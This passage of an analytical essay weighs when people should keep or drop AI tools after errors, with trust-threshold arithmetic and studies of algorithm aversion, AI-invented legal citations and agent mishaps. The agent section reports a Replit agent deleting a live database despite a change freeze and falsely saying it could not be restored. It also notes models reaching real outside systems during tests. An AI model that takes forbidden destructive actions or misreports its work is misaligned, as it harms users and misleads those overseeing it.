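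Suppose that it is the better kind and she follows it. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 90 who are ill and 90 who are healthy. Each correct flag multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, but each false alarm divides them by 0.3/0.1, or 3. The average change in the logarithm of the odds, per patient, is

0.09 × ln(0.9/0.7) − 0.09 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.08

Her confidence in the better machine therefore falls. The machine also correctly clears 810 healthy patients, but she doesn't order biopsies for them, so she gives it no credit.

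Once she thinks the machine is probably worse, she follows her own judgment. She now orders biopsies for 80 ill patients and 180 healthy ones, and can compare each result with the machine's recommendation. The machine was right about 234 of the 260, so her confidence recovers and she follows it again, until its false alarms lower her confidence once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the disease is rare enough, which with these figures means that no more than about 33% of patients have it. If more than about 65% have it, she may instead come to trust a worse machine permanently.

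In this model, a doctor who distrusts the machine can still learn about it, because she sees its recommendations and checks some of them against biopsies. But De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a doctor who gives the machine's errors too much weight. In the example, if she reacts to each error as if it were slightly more than two, even the evidence from her own biopsies counts against the better machine, and she rejects it permanently. That loss results directly from the kind of reaction that the adaptive argument is used to defend.

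The doctor would learn the truth about her machine if she found out what happened to every patient, or if she drew the right conclusion from the patients she leaves alone. The better machine flags 18% of all patients and the worse one 34%, so each unflagged patient is slight evidence that hers is the better one. In Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, Gurkan recommends learning from machines "constantly, not just selectively".

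These results are theorems, not observations of doctors, and they assume an unlimited series of cases and a machine that never changes. Real feedback is also less one-sided than in the model, since some cancers that a doctor misses are found later. Still, the model shows that someone can repeatedly overrule a better machine without disliking machines or reasoning carelessly about the cases she has checked.

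### When to try again

Someone who has dropped a tool can find out whether she was wrong by running a trial in which she checks every output. Let *q* be the probability that her distrust is mistaken, *N* the number of uses that would remain after the trial, and *D* what each of those uses would be worth to her if the tool were good. A trial of *k* checked uses costs her *V* for each one. If the trial settles the matter, she should retry when

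*qND* > *kV*

If one tool in ten is bad, about half the tools that the bookkeeper drops after a failure in the first 10 uses are good, so *q* is 0.5. Let *D* be 1 minute. To test the tool again, she types 20 invoices herself and then studies the tool's version of each closely. This takes an extra 2 minutes per invoice, or 40 minutes in total. With 200 invoices left, the expected benefit of the trial is 100 minutes, so she should try again. With 50 left, the expected benefit is 25 minutes, so she should not. The break-even point is 80 invoices.

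The formula leaves out the cost of misplaced trust because the person testing the tool catches its errors before they do damage. So a very high cost ratio doesn't justify refusing to test a doubtful tool, even though it is a good reason not to rely on one.

In practice a trial rarely shows for certain whether a tool is good. If the bookkeeper resumes using the tool only after 20 invoices without a failure, a bad tool has about a 1% chance of passing and a good one has an 18% chance of being rejected. A good tool also saves her only 40 seconds per invoice, rather than a full minute. With these corrections, she needs about 166 remaining invoices for the trial to be worthwhile. Ending the trial at the first failure reduces this to about 96, since bad tools usually fail early.

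The time needed for checking matters even more. If she needs only 12 extra seconds to compare each of the tool's entries with her own, the trial takes 4 minutes. By the simple formula, it is worth running if she has more than 8 invoices left. Someone who has given up a tool for a task she does every day should nearly always be willing to test it again when checking is this quick.

### Distrust that outlives a version

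AI developers now often replace a system within months, sometimes weeks, so a user who stopped using a system after it failed may distrust one that no longer exists. The product may still have the same name, and if she has deleted the app, she may never hear about the new version.

Suppose the bookkeeper knows that the old version was bad, and each release has a 20% chance of fixing the fault for good. The chance that the fault is gone is 20% after one release, 36% after two and 49% after three. If she has 200 invoices left and a trial takes 40 minutes, she breaks even when *q* is 20%. So she should ignore the first release and test the second, even though she has seen nothing herself that improved her opinion of the tool.

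Frequent releases also mean that the result of a trial is useful for less time. Someone who would use the tool only 30 times before the next version can save at most 30 minutes, so a 40-minute trial isn't worthwhile even if she is certain the fault has gone. Occasional users may therefore have good reason not to test their distrust, even when it is probably out of date.

Users who distrust automation can let someone else test it. If 50 such users work for one firm, they have 1,500 uses between them, and a single trial can inform them all. Denrell's research also suggests that other people help break the hot stove effect, since friends and bosses lead us to try things we would otherwise avoid. A manager who asks staff to test a new version may correct a mistake that none of them would have discovered alone.

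A new version of a system makes a good record out of date as well as a bad one, so the user who never had a failure and the user who left after one both have a reason to check it. But only the user who stayed will find out by accident if her opinion is wrong. Researchers could use usage logs to measure how large this problem is, by recording how many people return after a release and how carefully they check their first few results.

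### Stopping for a while

A defender of the adaptive argument can accept all this and reply that distrust should be temporary. After a failure, the user stops relying on the system, which protects her while she doesn't know what went wrong. She then runs a trial, checks the result, and relies on the system again if it passes. This keeps nearly all the protection of distrust and lets her start learning again.

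This is a good reply where checking is possible, and Denrell's mathematics supports it. The hot stove effect arises because people collect less evidence after a bad start. If they collect more evidence after a bad start than after a good one, the bias reverses, and they tend to think slightly too well of the system. Looking more closely after a failure therefore counteracts the effect.

But the reply justifies only a pause in relying on a system, which is weaker than the claim that people are right to abandon it for good. It also depends on people checking the outputs, and someone who can quickly check all of them has little reason even to pause. A pause is most useful to someone who can check 20 outputs but not 2,000.

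Someone also has to remember to run the trial, and people who have stopped using a system get no reminder from it. An organisation can set a date for the trial or keep a record of disagreements. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises trainees to write one line every time they overrule the model or it overrules them. The log can correct mistaken distrust only if someone later records who was right.

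For some decisions, people can't find out whether the advice they rejected was right without acting on it. An employer who rejects an applicant whom an algorithm recommended will probably never learn how well she would have done the job. The only direct test is to hire some of the applicants the employer doubts, and a bad hire does as much harm during a trial as at any other time. The employer therefore has to weigh the harm of misplaced trust again, and mistaken distrust can last as long as the employer is unwilling to take that risk.

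## Do people react to AI errors as the account predicts?

The bookkeeper and the doctor are imaginary people who always act on their thresholds. If real people behave in a similar way, whether by calculation or by habit, three things should happen when a machine fails:

1. Use should fall sharply, at least among people who have seen little of the machine.
2. Use should fall further when misplaced trust costs more relative to misplaced distrust.
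3. Use should fall less when the fallback is poor.

A sharp fall in use should be easier to see in individuals than in averages. Suppose 100 users have stopping thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 20%, and a failure raises everyone's estimate of the failure rate from 2% to 4%. Only the ten users whose thresholds lie between 2% and 4% should stop, but they should stop completely. Average use would fall only from 90% to 80%.

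To test the prediction about costs, an experimenter has to make one error costlier without changing the cost of the other. Raising the stakes is not enough, because it can make both errors costlier and hardly change the cost ratio.

The account also gives no general reason to react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to the same mistake by a person. A stronger reaction would make sense only if the machine's mistake did more harm or the user learned more from it. She could well learn more from it than from a mistake of her own if she has used the machine for only an hour and has forty years' experience of her own judgement.

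### How sharply does use fall?

Discussions of this question usually start with Dietvorst and colleagues, who ran five studies with 2,367 people in all. In one study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and predicted past students' percentile ranks among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, some made 15 of their own, some did both, and some skipped this stage. Everyone then chose to use either the model's forecasts or their own for all of the next ten students, and earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

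People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it. The same thing happened in the three other studies that varied what people saw, including one where people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's.

Participants had seen the model miss repeatedly, not fail once in a good record. They had read that "thoughtful analysts" built it, but its forecasts would have earned them an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means that fewer than a fifth were within five percentiles of the actual result. Participants had good reason to think less of the model, but no good reason to prefer their own forecasts, which would have earned $1.38. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

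The reaction came from a loss of confidence in the model. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was about 3.1 among people who had not seen its forecasts and 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in their own forecasts was about 2.6 in both groups. Seeing the model's errors therefore made the two ratings roughly equal, and most people who rated them equally chose their own forecasts. Unequal costs can't explain that preference, because wrongly choosing the model and wrongly choosing oneself cost the same here.

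Field evidence points the other way. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* examined 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by patients who could use an algorithm or rely on their own judgement. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this drop was smaller than the rise in use after their own mistakes.

This counts against the idea that danger makes people quick to abandon machines. A wrong dose harms the patient in the same way whoever chose it, so the harm from an error gives no reason for either asymmetry. The amount of evidence doesn't seem to explain the pattern either, because a patient who has set her own doses for years should learn little from one more mistake of her own, and more from a mistake by an algorithm she has only just started using. However, the data may understate the strongest reactions if patients who gave up the algorithm for good also dropped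 out of the records.

Lin then reproduced both patterns in a laboratory experiment. The asymmetry favoured humans when people made a single decision, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found, but favoured algorithms when people decided repeatedly. One possible reason is that someone who chooses afresh each time can use the algorithm once more, see how it does, and still change her mind, which people in the admissions study could not do. Most people who use software decide repeatedly, so the one-shot result is a poor guide to what they do after an error.

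An experiment with generative AI also found a gentle decline. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price, then received 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

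Each bid implies the failure rate that the bidder was acting on. Someone who pays a price *P* (in cents) loses *P* if the tool fails and gains 50 − *P* if it works. Her cost ratio is *P*/(50 − *P*), so her stopping threshold is 1 − *P*/50. Her bid is the highest price at which she would still use the tool, so the threshold at that price is the failure rate she is acting on. The table's last column gives the estimate Laplace's method would give from the ten attempts alone.

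| Failures seen | Average bid | Failure rate implied by the bid | Estimate from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 46% | 17% |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 52% | 33% |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 58% | 50% |

The implied rates assume that people care only about their average earnings. The rates also reflect each participant's doubts about writing a good prompt, which may be why they are all high. But those doubts should have been about the same in every group, and four extra failures raised the implied rate by only 12 percentage points, while the rate estimated from the evidence rose by 33. On average, people undervalued the tool when it was good and then reacted too little to further failures.

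That is closer to steady caution than to sudden abandonment. Still, everyone saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't show the effect of the first one, and the average bid could hide a few people who gave up entirely. Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could easily be chance.

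People can react too little to a machine's errors even when it is always wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students discussed four reasoning questions with a chatbot. Each question had two possible answers, and the students learned the right one after each conversation. When the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer, it won over 56% of the students who had disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In a fifth conversation, about a question on which they were unsure, it still won over 61%. By Laplace's method, an assistant that has been wrong all four times has a one in six chance of being right the next time, so the students would have done better to pick the answer it argued against.

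The third experiment gave the chatbot a harder task. In the fifth conversation, it argued against a correct answer that students had given with 95% confidence on average. The table shows how often it changed their minds.

| | Right four times before | Wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| **Students learned the correct answers** | 67% | 21% |
| **Students did not** | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. Without feedback, students could not tell a good record from a bad one, so the chatbot's record had no detectable effect. A tendency to back off after failures doesn't protect people from failures they don't notice, and people often ask AI about things they can't check.

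The fourth experiment compared chatbots with human advisers. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, chatbots persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with them, and humans persuaded 50%. If people were biased towards avoiding misplaced trust in machines, they should have been wary from the start. But participants in these experiments received course credit or a flat payment, so they lost nothing by being misled, and a bias that responds to real losses might not have appeared.

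A chatbot's record also mattered more than a person's. Chatbots that had been right four times out of four persuaded 90% of people in the final conversation, compared with 55% for those that had been right twice. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%. This resembles the harsher treatment of algorithms that Dietvorst and colleagues found, but the comparison between chatbots and people is imperfect because the human advisers often couldn't explain even a correct answer convincingly, and 53% of the people who talked to one thought it was an AI.

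### Does a poor fallback keep people using the machine?

Dietvorst and colleagues used a different task in two of their studies, asking people to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. On this task, human forecasts were about twice as far from the truth as the model's. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, but the effect was weaker. The reported test results allow a rough comparison between people who saw both forecasters and people who never saw the model perform. In the last column, 0 would mean that seeing the model made no difference to people's choices, and 1 would mean that it determined them completely.

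| Task and fallback | Extra error in human forecasts | Strength of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 15% | 0.38 |
| Students, a stranger's forecasts | 15% | 0.23 |
| Airlines, own forecasts (410 people) | 97% | 0.12 |
| Airlines, own forecasts (1,036 people) | 90% | 0.15 |

The account predicts this pattern, although other differences between the tasks may have contributed. The airline model was more accurate in absolute terms, so people saw smaller mistakes. They also saw ten forecasts instead of 15, and their choice applied to one paid forecast instead of ten.

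*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports more direct evidence from experiments in which participants learned how large the AI's or the human forecaster's previous error had been. The aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller and as the human's error got larger. People seem to compare the AI with the alternative when they have figures for both.

People often have only an impression of how good the alternative to a model is. In another of their studies, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of five. The easier target made people more confident in themselves (3.20 on the five-point scale, compared with 2.67 under the other payment rules) but not significantly more confident in the model, and fewer of them chose it. They would still have earned more by choosing the model, but their choices followed their own estimate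 of how well they could forecast, which was too high.

In the chatbot experiments, confidence had a similar effect. Among people whose first answer was right, the predicted chance that a chatbot would talk them out of it was 82% for those who had been 50% confident and 60% for those who had been 90% confident. Confidence was useful here because it protected a correct answer. Among people whose first answer was wrong, it made much less difference.

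Drivers on a large ridesharing platform may be making the same comparison. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* studied the rollout of an algorithm that recommends where drivers should go, and identified one source of resistance as the drivers' contextual experience, which is their fallback. They also tended to do what other drivers did, as people did in the experiment by Efferson and colleagues. A driver may also decline a recommendation because an algorithm that serves the whole platform can send her somewhere that is good for the platform but bad for her. In that case, her refusal is little evidence of how she reacts to errors.

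### Does the reaction follow the costs?

An experiment in Germany seems at first to show that people become more cautious when errors are more serious. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students to imagine running a business and to choose whether an algorithm or a human expert should provide its service. Each student considered one of six services, of which three were serious (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) and three were comparatively trivial (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). The algorithm always had a 70% chance of success and the human a 60% chance. Students knew these odds and earned €4 if the service succeeded.

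The algorithm was the better choice every time, yet only 51% chose it for the serious services, compared with 71% for the trivial ones.

A student missed out on €4 either by picking the algorithm when only the human would have succeeded or by picking the human when only the algorithm would have succeeded. The cost ratio of the two errors was therefore 1 for all six services, and choosing the human cost 40 cents on average whether the task was reading scans or picking recipes.

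The students may have been thinking about imaginary patients instead of their own earnings. Even then, preferring the doctors would make sense only if a failure by the algorithm did at least a third more harm than a failure by a doctor, because out of 100 scans the algorithm would fail on 30 and the doctors on 40. Some students may have believed this, for instance because they expected patients to feel betrayed by a machine. The success rates gave them no reason to believe it, and the experiment did not measure whether they did.

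The result is better evidence that people respond to high stakes as such. Outside the laboratory, trusting an unproven machine may often be the worse mistake in serious tasks, so a habit of avoiding machines when the stakes are high could serve people well in general. In this experiment, however, the habit raised the failure rate by ten percentage points. The students were also not reacting to errors, because they chose before seeing the algorithm do anything.

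The link with gravity is uncertain. The six services differ in many ways, and students rated the gravity of even recipe selection at 7.9 out of 10 on average. Filiz and colleagues compared all ten ways of dividing the services into two groups of three, and only the division by gravity produced a statistically significant difference, although one other came close. They also cite a study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which the size of the consequences had no effect on aversion.

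*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying only the harm from misplaced trust. Its 364 participants played military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI system classify 14 images. Except in a comparison group that saw no errors, the system flagged one harmless image as dangerous. This mistake was either severe or mild, and it came first, last or at a random point.

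Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last.

The failure rate was the same for severe and mild mistakes, so the account would predict the lower trust after severe ones if people's ratings reflect the harm they expect. But the difference in trust is small, and trust ratings are a weak guide to whether people will use a system. A severe mistake may also make the system look less competent. One participant complained that "a human would not have made that mistake", which is a judgement about the human fallback as well as about harm.

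The effect of timing is harder to justify. If a system's failure rate never changes, one mistake in 14 is the same evidence whenever it happens. A late mistake would be more worrying if the system might have changed, as the bookkeeper's tool might have after an update. But then a mild late mistake should also have alarmed people, and it didn't. People may have given too much weight to a vivid event they had just seen.

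The military setting did not lower trust overall, although all the significant differences between individual conditions came from that setting. Freel and colleagues deliberately left out missed dangers, so their results can't show whether people react more strongly to a false alarm or to a miss.

The two possible errors also differ in investing, where backing a bad company loses money and turning down a good one only forgoes a gain. An investor who minds losses more than missed gains should readily follow advice against investing and be suspicious of advice in favour. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, by Basu, Dennis and colleagues, reports this pattern in a series of studies that included two randomised experiments and a field study. AI advice against investing changed experts' evaluations, but advice in favour had no significant effect.

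But unequal costs alone can't explain this pattern, because experts did not show the same asymmetry towards human advice, and a bad investment loses as much money whoever recommended it. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* explains the pattern by what experts believed about AI. They thought it could apply explicit criteria, which are enough to reject a company, but lacked the tacit knowledge needed to recognise a good one. So when AI recommended investing, they looked at the company again themselves.

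Costs could still have played a part alongside these beliefs. If experts thought that AI was often wrong when it recommended investing, they might have ignored it even if a bad investment cost only modestly more than a missed good one, while still trusting human advice enough to follow it. The comparison with human advice shows that beliefs about the adviser matter. Testing whether costs matter too would require varying the loss from a bad investment while keeping the advice the same.

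### When the algorithm is the usual choice

People in most experiments on algorithm aversion probably think of the human as the normal choice and the algorithm as the new alternative. In two studies with 1,199 people, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, varied whether the human or the algorithm was the usual method. Participants read about a college that screens applicants or a company that tests loudspeakers. The usual method had been in place for ten years, 85% of the industry used it, and the organisation depended on it. Participants then read that either the usual method or the alternative had failed a test. The college's screener had missed 16 of 30 students who would not graduate, and the company's had missed 12 of 30 faulty speakers.

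The table shows how many people still recommended the method that had made the errors.

| | The human erred | The algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|
| **College, usual method** | 55% | 19% |
| **College, alternative** | 18% | 11% |
| **Loudspeakers, usual method** | 48% | 31% |
| **Loudspeakers, alternative** | 7% | 6% |

Tariq and colleagues conclude that describing the algorithm as the usual method can cancel or reverse the aversion. When the algorithm was the college's usual method, people recommended it after its errors (19%) about as often as they recommended a human after the same errors (18%). At the loudspeaker company, they favoured the algorithm by 31% to 7%.

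But these comparisons are between an established algorithm and a human newcomer. Among established methods, people forgave the human more often than the algorithm in each study, by 55% to 19% and by 48% to 31%. Being the usual method helps an algorithm that has made mistakes, but it helps a person more.

An account that weighs the consequences of each choice can explain why people favor the usual method. Dropping a method it depends on would disrupt a college, while dropping an alternative it hasn't adopted would not, so the college should tolerate a higher failure rate from the usual method. As this reasoning predicts, people in all four comparisons were more willing to keep the usual method than the alternative after the same errors.

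An equally good explanation does not involve costs. Ten years of use by most of an industry suggests that a method works, so one bad test should change people's opinion of it less. The bookkeeper who already had the equivalent of 1,000 invoices of evidence was in the same position. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but they did not vary the cost of switching or tell people how well the untested method performed. A simple preference for the status quo would also fit the results.

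None of these explanations accounts for all the responses. Participants also rated how serious and concerning the errors were, on a scale from 1 to 6. They judged the algorithm's errors more harshly than human errors, by 0.78 points when the college's usual method was human and by 0.31 when it was algorithmic. Yet missing 16 students does the same damage whichever method was usual, and participants could call an error serious without having to switch methods. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants didn't bear the consequences of an error or a change of method.

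### Which predictions hold?

The prediction about the fallback has the best support. People are more willing to keep using a machine when they know the alternative is worse, although they often overrate their own ability when they are the alternative.

The evidence only partly supports the prediction that use falls sharply after errors. Use dropped markedly when people watched a weak forecasting model work and then made one binding choice. It declined gradually in the bidding experiment and in repeated conversations with a chatbot, and insulin patients reacted less to the algorithm's mistakes than to their own. None of these studies followed individuals closely enough to show whether each person stopped using the system at a threshold.

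In the German experiment, people avoided the better option more often when the task sounded serious, which contradicts the claim that stakes should matter only if they change the cost ratio. Freel and colleagues' ratings are at least consistent with people responding to the cost of misplaced trust, but they don't show what people would have done.

These studies do not test the central prediction, that use falls further when misplaced trust does more harm relative to misplaced distrust. A simple test would give three groups a machine that succeeds eight times and then fails once. By Laplace's method, that failure raises the estimated failure rate from 10% to 18%. The first group loses 70 cents by relying on the machine when it fails and 10 cents by declining when it works, so it should stop using the machine once the estimate passes 12.5%, as it does after the failure. The second group loses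 10 cents for either error and the third loses 70 cents for either, so both should keep using the machine, because higher stakes alone don't change the threshold. If the third group stops as readily as the first, people are reacting to how much they could lose rather than to which error is worse.

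## In which uses of AI does misplaced trust cost more?

In an experiment, a researcher can set the penalty for each error in advance. Outside experiments, people have to estimate the harm each error does from what has happened to others, such as the fines courts impose or the hours it takes to rebuild a lost database. These estimates suggest that misplaced trust does more harm than misplaced distrust in several common uses of AI. They seldom show that people should stop using the system, because checking its output or limiting what it can do often prevents most of the harm.

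### Four properties that raise the cost ratio

| Property of the use | Effect on the cost of misplaced trust (*T*) | Effect on the cost of misplaced distrust (*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can undo the harm** | Rises from the cost of a repair to the whole loss | None |
| **Errors are hard to notice** | Rises, because damage builds up before anyone acts | None |
| **The fallback is cheap and good** | Rises, because the fallback would have avoided the error | Falls, because declining takes little effort |
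| **Opponents exploit trust** | Rises, because they aim for the most damaging failures | None |

If an undo step works for a share *u* of failures and costs *R* each time, while every other failure causes the full loss *L*, then

*T* = *uR* + (1 − *u*)*L*

When *L* is large, the few failures that nobody can undo make up most of *T*.

Errors are especially hard to notice in the output of language models. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that these models present invented content in the same fluent, confident prose as facts. Other kinds of AI can mislead experts too. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, describe clinicians who fully trusted a medical model's predictions, some of which its developers knew were wrong. People can't reduce their trust in response to a failure they never notice, so any protection has to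 come from caution beforehand.

If the fallback is poor, the cost ratio *z* stays low no matter how serious the errors are. For example, if the fallback errs 20% of the time, independently of the machine, *z* cannot exceed 4.

Opponents can raise *T* without much affecting the failure rate. Suppose the bookkeeper's tool misreads 20 invoices in every 1,000, and a fraudster adds one forged invoice that would lose the firm the equivalent of 3,000 minutes. The bookkeeper would have spotted the forgery while typing, but the tool accepts it. The failure rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%, but the average loss per failure rises from 32 minutes to about 173. This lowers her stopping threshold from 3.0% to 0.6%. The tool's long good record gives her little assurance, since the fraudster may be waiting for her to stop checking.

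### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers, and people representing themselves, have filed briefs that cite cases an AI system made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most involve people without a lawyer, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

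Charlotin's count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, so the problem may be shrinking. He mostly credits better AI. But his counts for past periods keep growing, so the counts for recent quarters may rise too. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December 2025, whereas Robert's figures imply about 944 cases from before 2026. Decisions also lag behind filings, sometimes by more than a year.

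The rate of false citations depends on the model. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight versions of ChatGPT on 92 legal drafting tasks and counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or had a different name. For the best version, from mid-2024, 1.23% of citations were false, compared with 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 25 citations has a 27% chance of containing at least one false one at the lower rate and an 82% chance at the higher rate.

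Penalties vary widely. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's list in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving a lawyer. Only 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. Many entries on Charlotin's list for people without a lawyer end in a warning.

In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Lagesen, 2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law, for a total of $2,000. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reports a later case with 15 invented citations and nine invented quotations. These rates would have produced a fine of $16,500, but the court capped it at $10,000.

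We can roughly estimate *z* from these figures. A lawyer who distrusts a citation can check it before deciding whether to use it, so *D* is the time she spends checking a sound citation. Lagesen (2026), in *Williams v. Honl*, ordered a lawyer's side to pay the opponent $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of work, or roughly $350 an hour. At that rate, a two-minute search to see whether a case exists costs about $12.

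Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer. As an illustration, LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* assumes that fully checking 25 citations could take eight hours, or about 19 minutes and $112 per citation.

In the table, *T* is each real penalty divided by the number of false items, minus the cost of the check. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) counts 15 invented citations and eight invented quotations in the last case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

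| Source of the penalty | Penalty per false item | *z* for a two-minute search | *z* for a full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Ringo*, per citation** | $500 | 42 | 3.5 |
| ***Williams*, six misused cases** | $1,341 | 114 | 11 |
| ***Couvrette*, 23 items** | $4,791 | 410 | 42 |

With a *z* of 42, a lawyer should search for every citation if more than 2.3% are false, and GPT-5.1's rate was nearly three times that. For reading the cases in full, *z* is only 3.5, so she should do so only if more than 22% are false. If she considers only the *Ringo* fine, she should check that the cases exist but has little reason to read them.

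That conclusion is too lenient, because the fine is only part of the harm. The *Williams* opponent lost 23 hours, and the court in *Couvrette* permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. A search would also have missed most of the errors in *Williams*, because the brief attributed its false quotations and unsupported legal claims mainly to real cases. However, nobody knows how many false citations escape notice. If only one in ten led to a penalty, the average penalty per false citation would be a tenth as large, and a self-interested lawyer would have less reason to check.

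The costs support checking the output rather than dropping the system. *z* is high largely because a lawyer can search for a case quickly, and a quicker search weakens the argument for giving up the tool. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court decision noting that lawyers can submit a whole brief to a commercial legal database to check its citations. If that takes ten minutes for 25 citations, *z* under the *Ringo* fine rises to about 213, yet the lawyer gives up almost nothing by continuing to use AI.

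The check also has to be independent of the system that made the error. A legal database would have shown that the lawyer in the $10,000 case had cited invented cases, but he told the court that Google's AI search would confirm that many of them were real.

AI can do some of the checking, but a lawyer still has to do the careful reading. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, replaced correct citations with wrong ones and tested 14 model configurations. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case, but in court opinions they caught only 37% to 61% of those that gave the wrong page of the right case. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an agent running GPT-5 found 84% of planted errors, but most of the passages it flagged were fine.

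Oregon's judges went further with lawyers who had already failed to check. In *Ringo* and *Williams*, the court allowed a new brief, but the same lawyer could file it only after certifying that they had not used generative AI to draft it. This condition resembles "stop after a failure", and it makes sense for a court that can't watch lawyers check their work. But the certification allows research services such as Westlaw and Lexis, and it is less clear that these are safe. Vaquill found that, of the American entries involving a lawyer, roughly 30 to 40 named products sold to lawyers.

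### Software agents that can delete or publish

A software agent can act before anyone sees its output, whereas a false citation does no damage until someone files it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025) describes how the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent also wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked.

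The rollback greatly reduced a loss that had looked permanent. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

Such limits can change the threshold substantially. Suppose an agent saves one hour per task, and rebuilding a deleted database takes 100 hours. A backup restores the data in one hour but works only 95% of the time. Alternatively, the agent works on a copy, and a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each change before applying it to the live database. If the agent ruins the copy, replacing it takes an hour.

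| Arrangement | *T* | *D* | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Live database, no backup** | 100 hours | 1 hour | 1.0% |
| **Live database, backup** | 5.95 hours | 1 hour | 14% |
| **Copy, with human review** | 1 hour | 45 minutes | 43% |

If the agent deletes data in 2% of tasks, its user should stop using it when there is no backup but keep using it under either of the other arrangements, even though it is equally unreliable in all three cases. Adding an undo step or limiting the agent's permissions lowers *T*, which removes the reason for distrust without making the agent more reliable.

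Limits on the agent require review, which uses up some of the time it saves. Without a backup, working on a copy is worth the extra 15 minutes only if the agent would delete data in more than about 0.25% of tasks, but with the backup that threshold rises to 4.8%. At a 2% deletion rate, the backup is therefore the better choice, provided someone has tested it. Lemkin had an undo step but didn't know that it would work.

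Publishing is harder to reverse than deleting, because a backup can restore a deleted file but can't make people forget a confidential report or email they have already read. Safeguards such as a delay, human approval or an account that can write drafts but not send them have to be in place before the action. These safeguards also help against attackers, because a stranger who tricks an agent into drafting a harmful message still needs a person to send it.

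The limits can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models entered real outside systems during tests, after a misconfiguration connected supposedly simulated environments to the internet. A user who relies on a restriction therefore has to allow for the chance that it is missing or faulty. If one in 20 restricted agents had full access to a live database with no backup, the average *T* in the last row of the table would rise from one hour to about 6, and the threshold would be 11%.

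When an AI agent can take destructive actions, the potential harm is a reason to limit what it can do. It is a reason to stop using the agent only if the owner can't restrict it or recover from its mistakes, and if a destructive action is likely enough that the expected harm outweighs the agent's benefits. After an accident, changing the agent's permissions usually addresses the danger more directly than trusting it less in general, and the agent remains useful for tasks in which it can do little damage.

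### Questions with an official answer one click away

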